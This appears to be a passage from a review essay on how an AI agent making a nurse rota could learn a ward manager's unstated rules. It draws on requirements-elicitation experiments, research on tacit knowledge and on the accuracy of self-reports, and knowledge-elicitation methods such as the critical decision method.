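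The agent might instead ask what went wrong with the last rota. It needs to know almost nothing to ask this, and people often remember a bad night better than a principle. Follow-up questions such as "Why was that a problem?" are easy too, since they assume only what the manager has just said. Norman compares this to the "Five Whys", Toyota's practice of asking why repeatedly until the root of a problem appears. But when Miyake asked people how a sewing machine worked and kept asking why, even the experts eventually admitted that they didn't understand. Asking about the last rota may also fail to reveal the pairing rule if everyone on the ward has always followed it, because the manager may have no bad night to remember.

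Showing the manager a draft can reveal a rule that neither the manager nor the agent would have mentioned, as the developers at Yamanashi found, but only if the draft breaks the rule. Suppose five of the thirty nurses work each night and the agent assigns them at random. There is about a 50% chance that the two new nurses will share at least one night in a thirty-night month. Otherwise, the manager approves the draft and the agent learns nothing about the rule. An agent that suspected a pairing rule could point out a night that the two nurses share, but it would need domain knowledge to suspect one.

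If the manager does object, the agent has to work out what the objection means. Bobu and colleagues show that a robot can at least detect when a correction doesn't match any feature on its list. They compare the effort a person puts into a push with the least effort that would have produced the same change in a listed feature. An inefficient push was probably meant to change something else. In a test with 12 people correcting a robot arm that carried a cup, pushes were significantly more efficient by this measure when the correction concerned a listed feature. When efficiency is low, their robot learns little or nothing from the push, so it avoids a false conclusion but still can't identify what the person wanted.

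An agent that can talk can also ask why the manager moved the nurse. The correction gives it something definite to ask about, so the targeting objection no longer applies. The agent still has to understand which other cases the reply covers. If the manager says "not those two together", the reason could be their inexperience or a personal quarrel. If the reason is inexperience, an agent that records only the two names will get next month's rota right, but it will put the next pair of new nurses on the same night when they arrive in September.

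## Do interviewers who know the field learn more?

Requirements analysts have faced a version of this problem for decades. They often know little about the hospital or bank that needs the software, and the customer has rarely had to explain the work to an outsider. Questioning the customer to find out what the software should do is called requirements elicitation. Unlike Miyake and Norman's students, analysts get answers, so researchers can measure what the analysts learn. The experiments are small, though, and most participants were students.

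### Fourteen students in Madrid

In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo had 14 master's students at a Madrid university act as analysts. In September 2012, each student held two open interviews (with no fixed list of questions) of up to 30 minutes each. One was about a text-messaging app, the sort of program students use every day. The other was about the control system for a battery-recycling plant, which only one student claimed to know anything about. After each interview, the student had 90 minutes to write a report. One of the researchers then checked the report against a list of just over 50 concepts, processes and requirements that described the system, and scored it by the percentage it included.

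In January, after a 40-hour course on requirements work, 13 of the students repeated the exercise with two new systems. They could be expected to know about one, a kiosk for enrolling at university, but not the other, a system for trading shares. Oscar Dieste, one of the researchers, played the customer in all the English interviews, and John Castro did so in all the Spanish ones.

| Mean score | Unfamiliar domain | Familiar domain |
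|---|---|---|
| September, with Dieste | 25% | 28% |
| September, with Castro | 51% | 48% |
| January, with Dieste | 40% | 46% |
| January, with Castro | 62% | 85% |

Neither round alone showed a statistically significant overall effect of domain knowledge. When Aranda and colleagues pooled the two, students scored 7.3 percentage points higher when they knew the domain (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 12), or about four more items on the list. Scores were 20.9 points higher after the course than before, and students who questioned Castro scored 26.7 points higher than those who questioned Dieste.

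The 7.3-point estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The four gaps in the table average about the same figure, and most of that average comes from the seven students who questioned Castro in January. The interview order also changed between rounds, with everyone starting with the familiar domain in September and the unfamiliar one in January. Suppose knowing the domain adds K points and going second, after the practice of one interview, adds O. The two domains were level on average in September, so K − O = 0. In January the familiar domain was 14.6 points ahead, so K + O = 14.6. K and O are therefore both 7.3, which is what the researchers' statistical model estimated for each.

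This assumes that K was the same in both months. If it wasn't, the scores are equally consistent with order having no effect and domain knowledge adding nothing in September but 14.6 points in January, after the students had learned how to interview. Aranda and colleagues consider training the most reasonable explanation for the difference between the rounds, though they do not rule out order. If training is the explanation, domain knowledge helps only interviewers who have learned how to interview.

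The table also shows that students did better in the unfamiliar domain after training than they had done in the familiar one before it, by 12 points with Dieste and 14 with Castro. Learning to interview may therefore have more than made up for not knowing the field. The trained students did better still in the domain they knew, so training did not make domain knowledge redundant.

The comparison has weaknesses. The systems differed between rounds, and no group repeated the exercise without taking the course. The students may also have known something about share trading, since 10 of the 13 said they were familiar with it. In interviews afterwards, though, they all admitted they did not really know how it worked, and those who had claimed the most familiarity had scored worst.

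Domain knowledge also saved the customer time. Interviews in familiar domains lasted about 24 minutes on average, compared with 30 in unfamiliar ones, and yielded slightly more information. Aranda and colleagues suggest they were shorter because analysts who know a domain infer some of what the customer wants instead of asking. A rota agent that assumed the ward followed ordinary practice would save the manager time in the same way, but it would miss the pairing rule.

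### Years of practice

If skill at asking questions could replace domain knowledge, it should be most valuable to people who lack that knowledge. Data from Aranda, Dieste and colleagues (2024), *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, allow a rough test. They ran 12 quasi-experiments between 2007 and 2015, since years of experience can't be assigned at random. Eight used the battery plant, with 88 participants, and four used the messaging app, with 36. Most participants were master's students, many of whom had worked in computing, and 21 were attending a conference on requirements. The participants include the 14 students from September 2012, so the two sets of results overlap.

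The researchers adjusted the scores for differences between the sessions, such as who played the customer. They then fitted a linear regression for each domain, with years of four kinds of experience as the predictors. The regressions included only people who had reported all four, which left 69 for the battery plant and 29 for the messaging app.

| Change in score per extra year of | Messaging app (familiar) | Battery plant (unfamiliar) |
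|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | +4.4 points | +0.5 |
| Requirements work | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| Software development | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Professional work in general | −2.6 | −0.5 |

Interviewing practice seems to have helped people who knew the domain but made almost no difference for those who didn't. Domain knowledge alone also did little. The regressions predict that someone with no experience of either kind would score 29.2% on the messaging app and 28.7% on the battery plant. These results are what one would expect if interviewing skill and domain knowledge worked together, since even a practised interviewer needs to know something about the field to notice that an answer is incomplete.

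This evidence is weak. The estimate of 4.4 points a year is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), and neither is the regression for the messaging app as a whole (p = 0.20). Only one person who interviewed about the app had five or more years of interviewing experience. Based on the published standard errors, the difference between 4.4 and 0.5 has a standard error of about 2.5, so it could well be due to chance. The estimates for professional work are also hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, in which the advantage of a familiar domain grew by about 1.2 points with each year of professional experience, whereas here it shrinks.

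The finding that experience gave no benefit in the unfamiliar domain is based on more people and a much wider range of experience, up to 30 years. It also agrees with older research that Aranda and colleagues review. Pitts and Browne, for instance, studied 54 professional analysts with an average of 11 years' experience and found a correlation of only 0.075 between experience and the number of requirements the analysts drew out.

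Aranda and colleagues do see one benefit of experience in both domains: people with more years of requirements work rarely got very low scores. But few participants had many years of experience, so there were few chances to see an experienced one do badly.

People can interview customers for a decade without anyone telling them what they missed, so years of practice are not a reliable measure of skill. The students in Madrid improved a good deal after a 40-hour course, including in the unfamiliar domain. An agent could therefore be much better at asking questions than the average analyst, but the evidence gives little reason to think that its skill would help as much in a field it didn't know as in one it knew.

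### General and specific questions

Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012), in *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, examined the questions interviewers ask. They classed final-year information systems students as having high or low knowledge of particular domains, then paired them for practice interviews. In each pair, one student studied a detailed description of the domain to play the customer, while the other prepared questions. Over two years, 58 students took part. The domains were a university library, a law firm, university registration and biomedical experiments.

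The researchers counted a question as general if it would suit almost any system, for example, how many people will use it. They counted a question as specific if it concerned the domain itself, for example, "What happens when a reader does not return a book on time?" Later in the course, teams of two or three students prepared questions for the real customers they were building software for.

| Mean number of questions prepared | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
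|---|---|---|
| Specific, practice interviews | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Specific, real customers | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| General, practice interviews | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| General, real customers | 8.3 | 6.4 |

Teams that did not know their customer's field prepared fewer specific questions than teams that did, a statistically significant difference, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general questions. At least half of the 12 teams that did not know the field prepared no specific questions.

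On the ward, "Are there any rules I should know about?" is a general question, and "Can two newly qualified nurses share a night?" is a specific one. An agent that behaved like these students would ask the first and not think of the second. We can't tell whether it would learn less as a result, because Hadar and colleagues counted the questions that students prepared and did not measure what they found out. The students in Madrid who knew nothing about battery recycling still got half the list from Castro, so an outsider can learn a lot from a forthcoming customer. The domains may also account for some of the difference, because in the second year everyone with domain knowledge prepared questions about university registration and everyone without it prepared questions about biomedical experiments.

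Hadar and colleagues also interviewed five analysts with 8 to 16 years of experience, all of whom said the findings matched their own work. One said that without domain knowledge "you don't know what you don't know". Another said that general questions are always necessary, but that the real conversation comes from specific ones and soon ends without them.

The same five analysts agreed that domain knowledge can also do harm by making an analyst's point of view rigid. One admitted to sometimes interrupting customers and then finding out that they had meant something else. An analyst from a consultancy said that consultants earn their fee fastest by duplicating the last project, so they may not want to hear how a new customer differs. The students mentioned such problems far less often than the analysts did, and those without domain knowledge made only 2 of the 17 remarks about harm.

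### The intelligent ignoramus

Worries like these led the computer scientist Daniel Berry to argue that a requirements team needs someone who doesn't know the field. Niknafs and Berry trace the idea to 1995, when Berry reported doing better than expected at specifying software for unfamiliar domains. P. Burkinshaw had already suggested something similar at a NATO conference in 1969, where he advised giving a system's documentation to "some intelligent ignoramus", who would find the holes in it.

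The argument is that people who know a field share assumptions they no longer notice. An expert analyst and an expert customer can talk for an hour without mentioning something they both take for granted, even if they understand it differently. An outsider asks what they mean, so one of them has to explain. If the ward manager told an agent that nurses could swap nights freely "except the new ones, obviously", an expert might accept this without asking, while an outsider would ask why it was obvious.

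This is weak support for the strong claim that an agent with no knowledge of a field can learn everything by asking, because Berry's ignoramus is ignorant only of the domain. In *Importance of Ignorance*, Berry (2012) requires someone who knows computing thoroughly and is good enough with language to spot inconsistent statements without understanding all their details. Berry also wants the client to supply at least one domain expert, so the outsider adds to existing expertise. The outsider also needs something to be puzzled by. Burkinshaw's reader had the documentation and a system to try out, whereas the rota agent starts with a short request that contains no inconsistencies. Ignorance is likely to be more useful to the agent later, once the manager has begun to explain.

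Berry, in *Requirements Engineering*, also describes "ignorance hiding", a way to write a specification without understanding the client's field. It borrows from abstract data types, which programmers define by the operations a program can perform on them rather than by their contents. A rota agent might record that every night shift must have an acceptable skill mix, and that the manager can say whether a given list of names has one, without learning what makes a mix acceptable. Berry reports that specifications written this way for one client needed none of the usual changes while the program was being built, but this is a single case recounted by the people involved. In the rota example, the manager would also have to check every night's names, because only the manager knows what makes a mix acceptable.

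*The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Engineering Activities*, a paper by Niknafs and Berry that shares its title with Ali Niknafs's thesis, tests whether people new to a domain improve a team. Forty teams of three brainstormed requirements for a word processor that handles text running in both directions, such as Persian with English words in it. Some participants knew a language written from right to left, and the others were new to the domain. Each team had a half-hour lesson and then half an hour to type as many ideas as it could. Judges who knew the domain decided which ideas were relevant, which of those were feasible, and which of the feasible ones were new.

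| Team members new to the domain | Median ideas | Relevant | Feasible | Innovative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| One | 16 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Two | 17 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Three | 31.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

Teams made up only of newcomers had by far the most ideas, but hardly more relevant ones than other teams. The researchers had predicted that mixed teams would beat teams of insiders. The medians for feasible ideas fit that prediction, but the researchers call their results "not conclusive". Aranda and colleagues report that Niknafs's analysis of all 40 teams found that the mix of newcomers and insiders had no significant effect.

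Education could also explain much of the pattern. The all-newcomer teams had only computer science students, nearly all of them specialising in software engineering, while teams of insiders had one computer science student on average. The researchers found that educational background had a significant effect of its own, and they mainly recommend adding a newcomer with a background in computing, rather than just anyone who doesn't know the field.

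A more basic reason not to rely on these results here is that nobody in a brainstorming session questions a client. A team gets credit for any good idea, but an analyst has to find out what one customer wants. The pairing rule already exists on the ward, and an agent that made thirty original suggestions for the rota could still miss it. Aranda and colleagues suspect that the brainstorming results reflect *Einstellung*, the tendency to get stuck on familiar solutions. That would hinder people more when they are inventing something than when they are asking someone about it.

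Berry's argument is still a useful warning about the risks of domain knowledge. A language model that has read a great deal about nursing is more like the analyst who finishes the customer's sentences than the ignoramus. It could easily fill in the ward's rules from general practice without treating them as guesses.

### The customer's part

In Madrid, who answered the questions made more difference than anything the researchers measured about the students. Castro and Dieste had studied the same written descriptions, so the 26.7-point gap can't come from Castro having better information. Language may explain part of it. Castro's interviews were in Spanish, the first language of everyone present, while Dieste's were in English, a second language for him and all but one of the students. The rest may come from how the two men talked, but these explanations can't be separated with only two customers.

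Both were also unusually good sources. They had a complete description of each system to learn from, and they tried to answer each question fully without volunteering anything more. Real customers often do volunteer information, so a poor question may still bring out something useful, and the experiments may exaggerate how much good questions matter. But real customers also forget things or never knew them, and then even an excellent question gets a bad answer or none.

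The checklist also limits what the study can show about local norms. Aranda and colleagues deliberately chose simple systems with few users and no business rules, meaning rules an organisation follows in its work, such as the ward's pairing rule. The scores therefore reflect how well students picked up the outline of a system in a first conversation, and are almost no evidence of whether they would have discovered a rule like that. Domain knowledge could matter more for such rules, and the researchers expect that it may have larger effects later in a project. Dieste and Castro had also already read everything on the checklist in plain words and could repeat it, whereas the head nurse at Yamanashi who found a draft rota unnatural had no such description to work from.

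## Can practitioners state the standards they work by?

*The Tacit Dimension* (1966), by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, gives the classic account of why practitioners might be unable to state their standards. It starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand, but they usually can't say how they do it. If much of a ward manager's skill is like this, an agent could ask excellent questions and still not learn the standards the manager works by.

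Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, had already used the examples of cycling and swimming and offered an explanation. He distinguishes the things people attend to, which they can name, from the things they rely on while attending to something else, which they may be unsure or ignorant of. A manager looking over a draft rota might attend to whether Friday night will be safe while relying on a dozen facts about the five people on shift without noticing any of them. Concentrating harder wouldn't necessarily help, because on Polanyi's account a detail loses its meaning when someone focuses on it alone.

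Polanyi's examples show that some knowledge is hard to put into words, but not how much of any particular job depends on it. People who can't say how they recognise a face can still say whose face it is, and a head nurse who can't explain why a draft rota looks unnatural can still say that it does. An agent may therefore learn nothing by asking "How do you tell a good rota?" but a good deal by asking "Is this one all right?" It would need many verdicts to work out the pattern, though, and each would take up the head nurse's time.

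The right prompt can also draw out knowledge that people can't put into words. Polanyi mentions that police can show a witness a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which the witness puts together a likeness. He points out that the witness still can't say how they match a remembered nose to one in the collection, but the police get the likeness without that explanation.

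### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist of science Harry Collins argues in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things, which he calls relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviews of the book, that it is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise what the other person needs to know, which he calls "mismatched saliences". The pairing rule is an example of mismatched saliences, so a question about it gets a good answer once somebody thinks to ask. Secrets are harder to ask about, because a manager who keeps a nurse off nights due to an illness may not want to tell an agent why, and perhaps shouldn't. The agent can still ask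 which shifts the nurse can work.

Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Nursing involves plenty of it. An experienced nurse, for example, may find a difficult vein by feel without being able to explain how. Collins thinks such skills can be made explicit in principle, but that doesn't help an agent that can only ask the nurse. Making a rota, however, involves almost no somatic knowledge. The agent only needs to know who has the skill, and the manager can tell it that.

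Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Collins's examples include the rules of language and a master baker's judgement of how flawed a loaf can be and still be acceptable. He thinks machines can take over much of a baker's work, but not that judgement. A ward's sense of fairness is similar. If the agent asks how many more weekends one nurse can work than another, the manager may say "two at most", then make exceptions for someone who swapped at Christmas and someone who owes a colleague a favour.

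Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, uses algebra to explain why listing the exceptions might not help. A beginner has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, that a capital *X* may mean something else, and that *x* can stand for different amounts in different equations. As the list of such rules grows, it becomes more like a record of every past use of *x*, which is no guide to new uses. Similarly, an agent could collect a hundred of the manager's rulings on fairness and still not know how to decide the next case.

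Collins claims only that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". Language models complicate even this claim, because his own example of collective knowledge is the use of language, and they have learned that mostly from text, without growing up in any community. So a model may have a good deal of the collective knowledge that has left a large written record. One ward's idea of fairness has left little written record beyond old rotas and perhaps some complaints.

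Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, rejects the category of collective tacit knowledge, arguing that Collins's evidence involves only social interaction and doesn't establish facts about a collective. If that is right, each nurse has a personal sense of what is fair, and these senses overlap enough for the ward to function. An agent that questioned only the manager would then learn only the manager's sense of fairness.

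Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them. When a manager answers "You just get a feel for it", the agent can't easily tell whether a better question would have produced a rule.

### Copying a laser

Collins developed these ideas from a study of physicists. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, soon known as the TEA laser, and other laboratories tried to copy it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at each, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique.

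Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that copied the laser had learned from another that already had one working, through visits, phone calls or people moving between them. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes one thing that people copying the laser missed. The lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance would stop the laser from working. A circuit diagram shows that the two parts connect, but not how far apart they are. People who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. Those who had visited another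 laboratory knew to build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Even the laboratories with working lasers did not know everything that mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found the work impossible, and Collins estimates that talking to its peers could have saved it perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. If a visitor had asked the source laboratory how precise the electrodes needed to be, it would probably have given an honest but wrong answer.

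Some scientists also held information back because they felt they were competing. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what was important left without learning it. One scientist told Collins that he had always given "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

The study is a stock example of knowledge that nobody can write down, but Collins himself now classes much of what the laser builders knew as relational, meaning that they could have explained it if they had known what to explain. The early articles were also meant mainly to establish who had built the laser first. A later one included scale drawings and part numbers, but one laboratory still phoned its authors to check the tolerances before following it. Relational knowledge can still take a long time to spread. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat some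 Russian measurements of sapphire, and Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

Questions did help the laser builders. When their first laser didn't work, they knew they had more to ask, so they phoned or visited again. A rota agent has no equivalent test, and learns that a draft is wrong only if the manager objects.

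### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that, besides knowing things they can't tell, people confidently give explanations of their own behaviour that they have no way of knowing to be true. In one study, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

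Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, is closer to a manager's work. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five factors: whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then estimated how much each factor had affected each rating. The researchers could work out the real effects by comparing the ratings of people who had read different versions. They also asked a separate group, who saw no file, to predict how such factors would affect their judgement.

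| Rating | Correlation of readers' explanations with the real effects | Correlation of readers' explanations with outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their view of the applicant's intelligence, but for the other three ratings their explanations were almost unrelated to the real effects or slightly negatively correlated with them. For all four ratings, they gave much the same answers as people who had read nothing. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that the readers were judging what would plausibly affect such a rating, not recalling how they had made up their minds. This worked for intelligence because everyone knows what is supposed to count. Each correlation is based on only five factors, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the agreement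 with outsiders is high throughout.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that an accurate explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. An agent could apply the same test to the answers it gets to its questions. A language model trained on text about hospitals can already produce a plausible account of why managers reject rotas. If a manager's explanation draws on the same common sense, the agent has used the manager's time to get something it could have written itself.

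People describe their standards better when their training has taught them what to consider. Earlier researchers had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how heavily they weighed different pieces of information, then compared the answers with the weights that best fitted their actual judgements. The stated and fitted weights differed seriously but partly agreed, and Nisbett and Wilson attributed the agreement to experts remembering the rules they had learned. This helps a rota agent only modestly, because an agent can often look up the standards that a profession teaches formally, and the roster-makers in Victoria had received no training from their employers in making a safe roster.

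Most of the people in Nisbett and Wilson's own studies were students or shoppers making a single judgement, not practitioners describing work they did every month. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that people know a great deal about their own past, plans and opinions. Their findings give an agent reason to doubt a manager's account of why they preferred one draft to another, or of how much weight requests really get, but not a manager's statement that a nurse is on leave or that new nurses never share a night.

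### When to trust a verbal report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that researchers often get inaccurate answers because they ask for information people can't reliably report. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, or were attending to a moment ago, because it is still in short-term memory. They have to retrieve anything older from long-term memory, and may fail or recall something similar but wrong. If they never attended to something, they have no memory of it to retrieve, but they may still infer a plausible answer when asked.

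Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which a boy played a game where patterns signalled whether he would win. He learned to predict the result correctly, but when the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a rule that didn't fit the patterns. An agent that responds to "I just know" by asking again for a rule could also get an incorrect one.

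Ericsson and Simon argue that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed encouraged people to guess in this way. Some questions contained enough background for people to answer without remembering anything, and others came too long after the event. Others were about something that could not have been in memory, such as how a reader would have reacted to a story without a certain passage. When experimenters ask about something specific at the right time, people's answers can match what they do very closely. In one card-sorting study, people's stated reasons matched where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

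Ericsson and Simon agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people can report what they are attending to, what they plan to do and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon also concede that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review were not designed to test people's memory of their own thinking, and that settling the matter would take new experiments.

If Ericsson and Simon's model is right, agents usually ask clarifying questions at a bad time. An agent normally asks before it starts, and asks for a general rule or a prediction, such as "If two nurses want the same weekend off, who should get it?" The manager isn't dealing with such a clash then and has to construct an answer. "Why did you move that nurse?", asked just after the manager has changed a draft, is more likely to draw on what the manager was thinking. By Ericsson and Simon's reasoning, a "yes" to "Was that to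 even out the nights?" is also weaker evidence than the same reason given unprompted, because the manager can agree without recalling anything.

A principal's answers can also set a standard, however, as well as report one. The manager has the authority to decide who gets the weekend, and may settle the policy by answering. The agent can then follow that policy even if it describes previous rotas poorly. The agent will run into trouble only if the manager keeps judging drafts in the old way.

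Practice makes it harder for people to report how they do a task. Ericsson and Simon explain that as people repeat it, the steps become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory, so people perform them much faster but can no longer report them. A manager who has made rotas for ten years may therefore describe the process less fully than one who started last month, despite being much better at making them.

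### Unable to say, too obvious to say, and wrong

People who call expertise "tacit" often mix up three problems. One is that the expert can't put the standard into words, like a head nurse who can say only that a draft looks unnatural. In that case, the agent can at least tell that it hasn't got an answer, and it can ask the expert to judge drafts instead.

In other cases, such as the pairing rule, the expert could state the standard but finds it too obvious to mention. The agent has less warning because the manager's answers are true and seem complete. A specific question would fix the problem. Experts leave out a lot this way, and some interview methods recover part of it.

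The expert may also say something false and believe it, as did the laboratory that insisted on precise electrodes and the shoppers who denied that position had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel sure of an explanation when it is plausible and comes to mind easily, whether or not it is true. The manager's confidence may therefore not help the agent tell a false answer from a true one.

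To see why this is the most dangerous of the three, suppose the manager tends to reject any draft that leaves a Friday night without a long-serving nurse, but has never noticed doing so. The agent has read enough about hospitals to think there is a 30% chance of such a habit. The invented times are the same as in the pairing-rule example: 60 minutes to repair a rota that ignores the habit, 15 minutes of complaints if the agent allows for a habit that doesn't exist, and one minute to ask a question. Without asking, the agent would put a long-serving nurse on every Friday night, because that loses 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 minutes on average, while ignoring the possibility loses 0.3 × 60 = 18. The manager would be happy with the result.

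Instead, the agent asks whether Fridays need anyone in particular, and the manager sincerely replies, "No, I only look at the spread of nights." If the agent treats every answer as correct, it ignores Fridays, and the manager loses an hour. If the manager had said "I couldn't tell you", the agent would have kept its 30% estimate and produced the better rota. The false answer also removes the agent's doubt, so it has no reason to investigate further.

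Asking can still be the right policy on average. If managers without the habit always say so, even an agent that accepts every answer will do better by asking, unless managers with the habit deny it more than about 53% of the time. The agent could do better still by allowing for mistakes. If it expected one in five managers with the habit to deny it, a "no" would lower its estimate from 30% to about 8%. That is too low to justify planning every Friday around the habit, but ignoring it would still waste nearly five minutes on average, so a further check that takes a minute of the manager's time would be worthwhile.

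General knowledge of nursing does little to prevent this kind of mistake. It can help an agent notice an answer that sounds odd, but the readers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment gave the explanations that outsiders expected, and most of those were wrong. A well-read agent would expect a manager to say "I only look at the spread of nights", so the answer wouldn't sound odd. Old rotas would be a better check. If six of the thirty nurses are long-serving and five nurses work each night, assigning them at random would leave about 15 Fridays a year without a long-serving nurse. If last year's rotas have no such Fridays, the agent can show the manager the pattern and ask whether to keep to it.

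## Which ways of questioning recover what experts leave out?

In the 1970s, programmers began to build expert systems, programs meant to match specialists at tasks such as medical diagnosis. Many stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a "knowledge engineer" first had to get that knowledge out of the specialist. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) lists acquiring experts' knowledge among the important problems in designing such systems. Researchers adopted Feigenbaum's name for this problem, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

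An expert system had no general knowledge to fill the gap when a specialist left something out and the engineer didn't notice. A system built from a ward manager's first account of the job would have had rules about leave and shift numbers but none about newly qualified nurses. Engineers and psychologists therefore looked for better ways to question specialists.

### Structured interviews

In an unstructured interview, the engineer says something like "Tell me how you make a rota" and follows the conversation. In a structured interview, the engineer decides beforehand what to cover and in what order. *Interviewing for knowledge* recommends moving from general to specific and mixing open, closed and probing questions. On the ward, the engineer might start with "What do you have to settle when you make a rota?", then ask "Which combinations of staff do you avoid?", and finish with "Does that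 apply to day shifts too?"

Agarwal and Tanniru (1990), in *Knowledge Acquisition Using Structured Interviewing*, compared structured and unstructured interviews in an experiment with senior managers from industry. The researchers judged the structured interviews more efficient and more effective.

This suggests that interviewers can learn more by following a procedure. But the interview structure already contained knowledge about the domain. Agarwal and Tanniru based it on a model of the business decision, including its subjective and qualitative aspects. Whoever built that model had to understand something about such decisions before the interviews began.

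The person who designs an interview plan may not need to know the particular workplace, though. Someone who had scheduled airline crews but never worked in a hospital could write a plan for hospital rotas, with headings for legal limits, staff preferences and people who shouldn't work together. An agent following it would ask about the pairing rule, and the same plan could be used on thousands of wards.

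Structuring an interview doesn't always make a visible difference. In *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Interview Techniques*, Reichental (2006) surveyed practitioners on software projects that took up to 400 hours of work. Neither the structure of their interviews nor the specificity of their questions had a strong effect on how well the interviews worked. The samples were small and Reichental had not validated the rating scales, so the survey could have missed a moderate benefit.

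### Thinking aloud and retelling an incident

When experts think aloud, they do the task while saying whatever comes to mind, and the engineer records them and interrupts as little as possible. Nobody has to come up with the right question. The experts also report thoughts as they occur, which is when Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that reports will be most accurate.

Thinking aloud while working would suit a ward manager, who makes the rota at a desk every month. At Tuesday night, the manager might say, "Not her, he's already on and they're both new." But the manager has to do the job the agent was supposed to take over. Thinking aloud through just one difficult week might be a reasonable compromise.

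Thinking aloud is less practical in an emergency. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, point out that researchers can't schedule unusual incidents and that people are usually unwilling to give a running commentary during one. They describe an alternative called the critical decision method, which Klein and colleagues developed while studying fire commanders. The interviewer asks about an incident afterwards, in roughly these steps:

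1. The interviewer and the expert choose a recent, unusual incident in which someone less experienced might have failed.
2. The expert tells the whole story, with few interruptions.
3. They go over it again and draw up a timeline of events, including what the expert knew and noticed at each point.
4. Wherever the expert's understanding of the situation changed, the interviewer asks which cues changed it, and what the expert was trying to do and expected to happen.
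5. At each decision, the interviewer asks what else the expert could have done, why they didn't do it, and what a less experienced person might have done.

Interviewers also ask about errors, missing information and similar past cases. In one interview, a commander described ordering a crowd to move back from a fire after remembering a billboard that crashed into the street when its supports burned away.

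On the ward, this method could reveal a rule nobody had ever broken. Suppose the manager describes a Friday when an experienced nurse phoned in sick two hours before a night shift. The manager rang four people and eventually persuaded someone to come in on a day off. The agent sees from the staff list that another nurse was free and asks why the manager didn't ring her. The manager replies, "She's newly qualified, and so was one of the others on that night." The agent could find the rule by asking about an option the manager had passed over, even though nothing had gone wrong that night.

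Klein and MacGregor also suggest asking, "How might a less experienced officer have behaved differently?" An agent can ask this without knowing anything about firefighting, or about nursing if it changes "officer" to "manager". The question prompts the expert to imagine someone who doesn't know what the expert takes for granted, so it ought to help recover standards that people leave out because their colleagues all know them.

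The method has weaknesses. Klein's earlier research found that experts rarely report considering more than one option, so the manager may never have thought of ringing the newly qualified nurse. If so, the manager worked out the explanation afterwards, though it can still describe a real rule. Klein and MacGregor also had particular trouble finding out which cues experts used when they recognised a situation at once, because the experts were less conscious of those cues.

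Experts may also misremember the incidents they describe. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) cites research in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after a first interview. This shows that their accounts were stable, but not that they were accurate. Militello also says that an interviewer may spend up to two hours on a single incident.

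### A method for beginners

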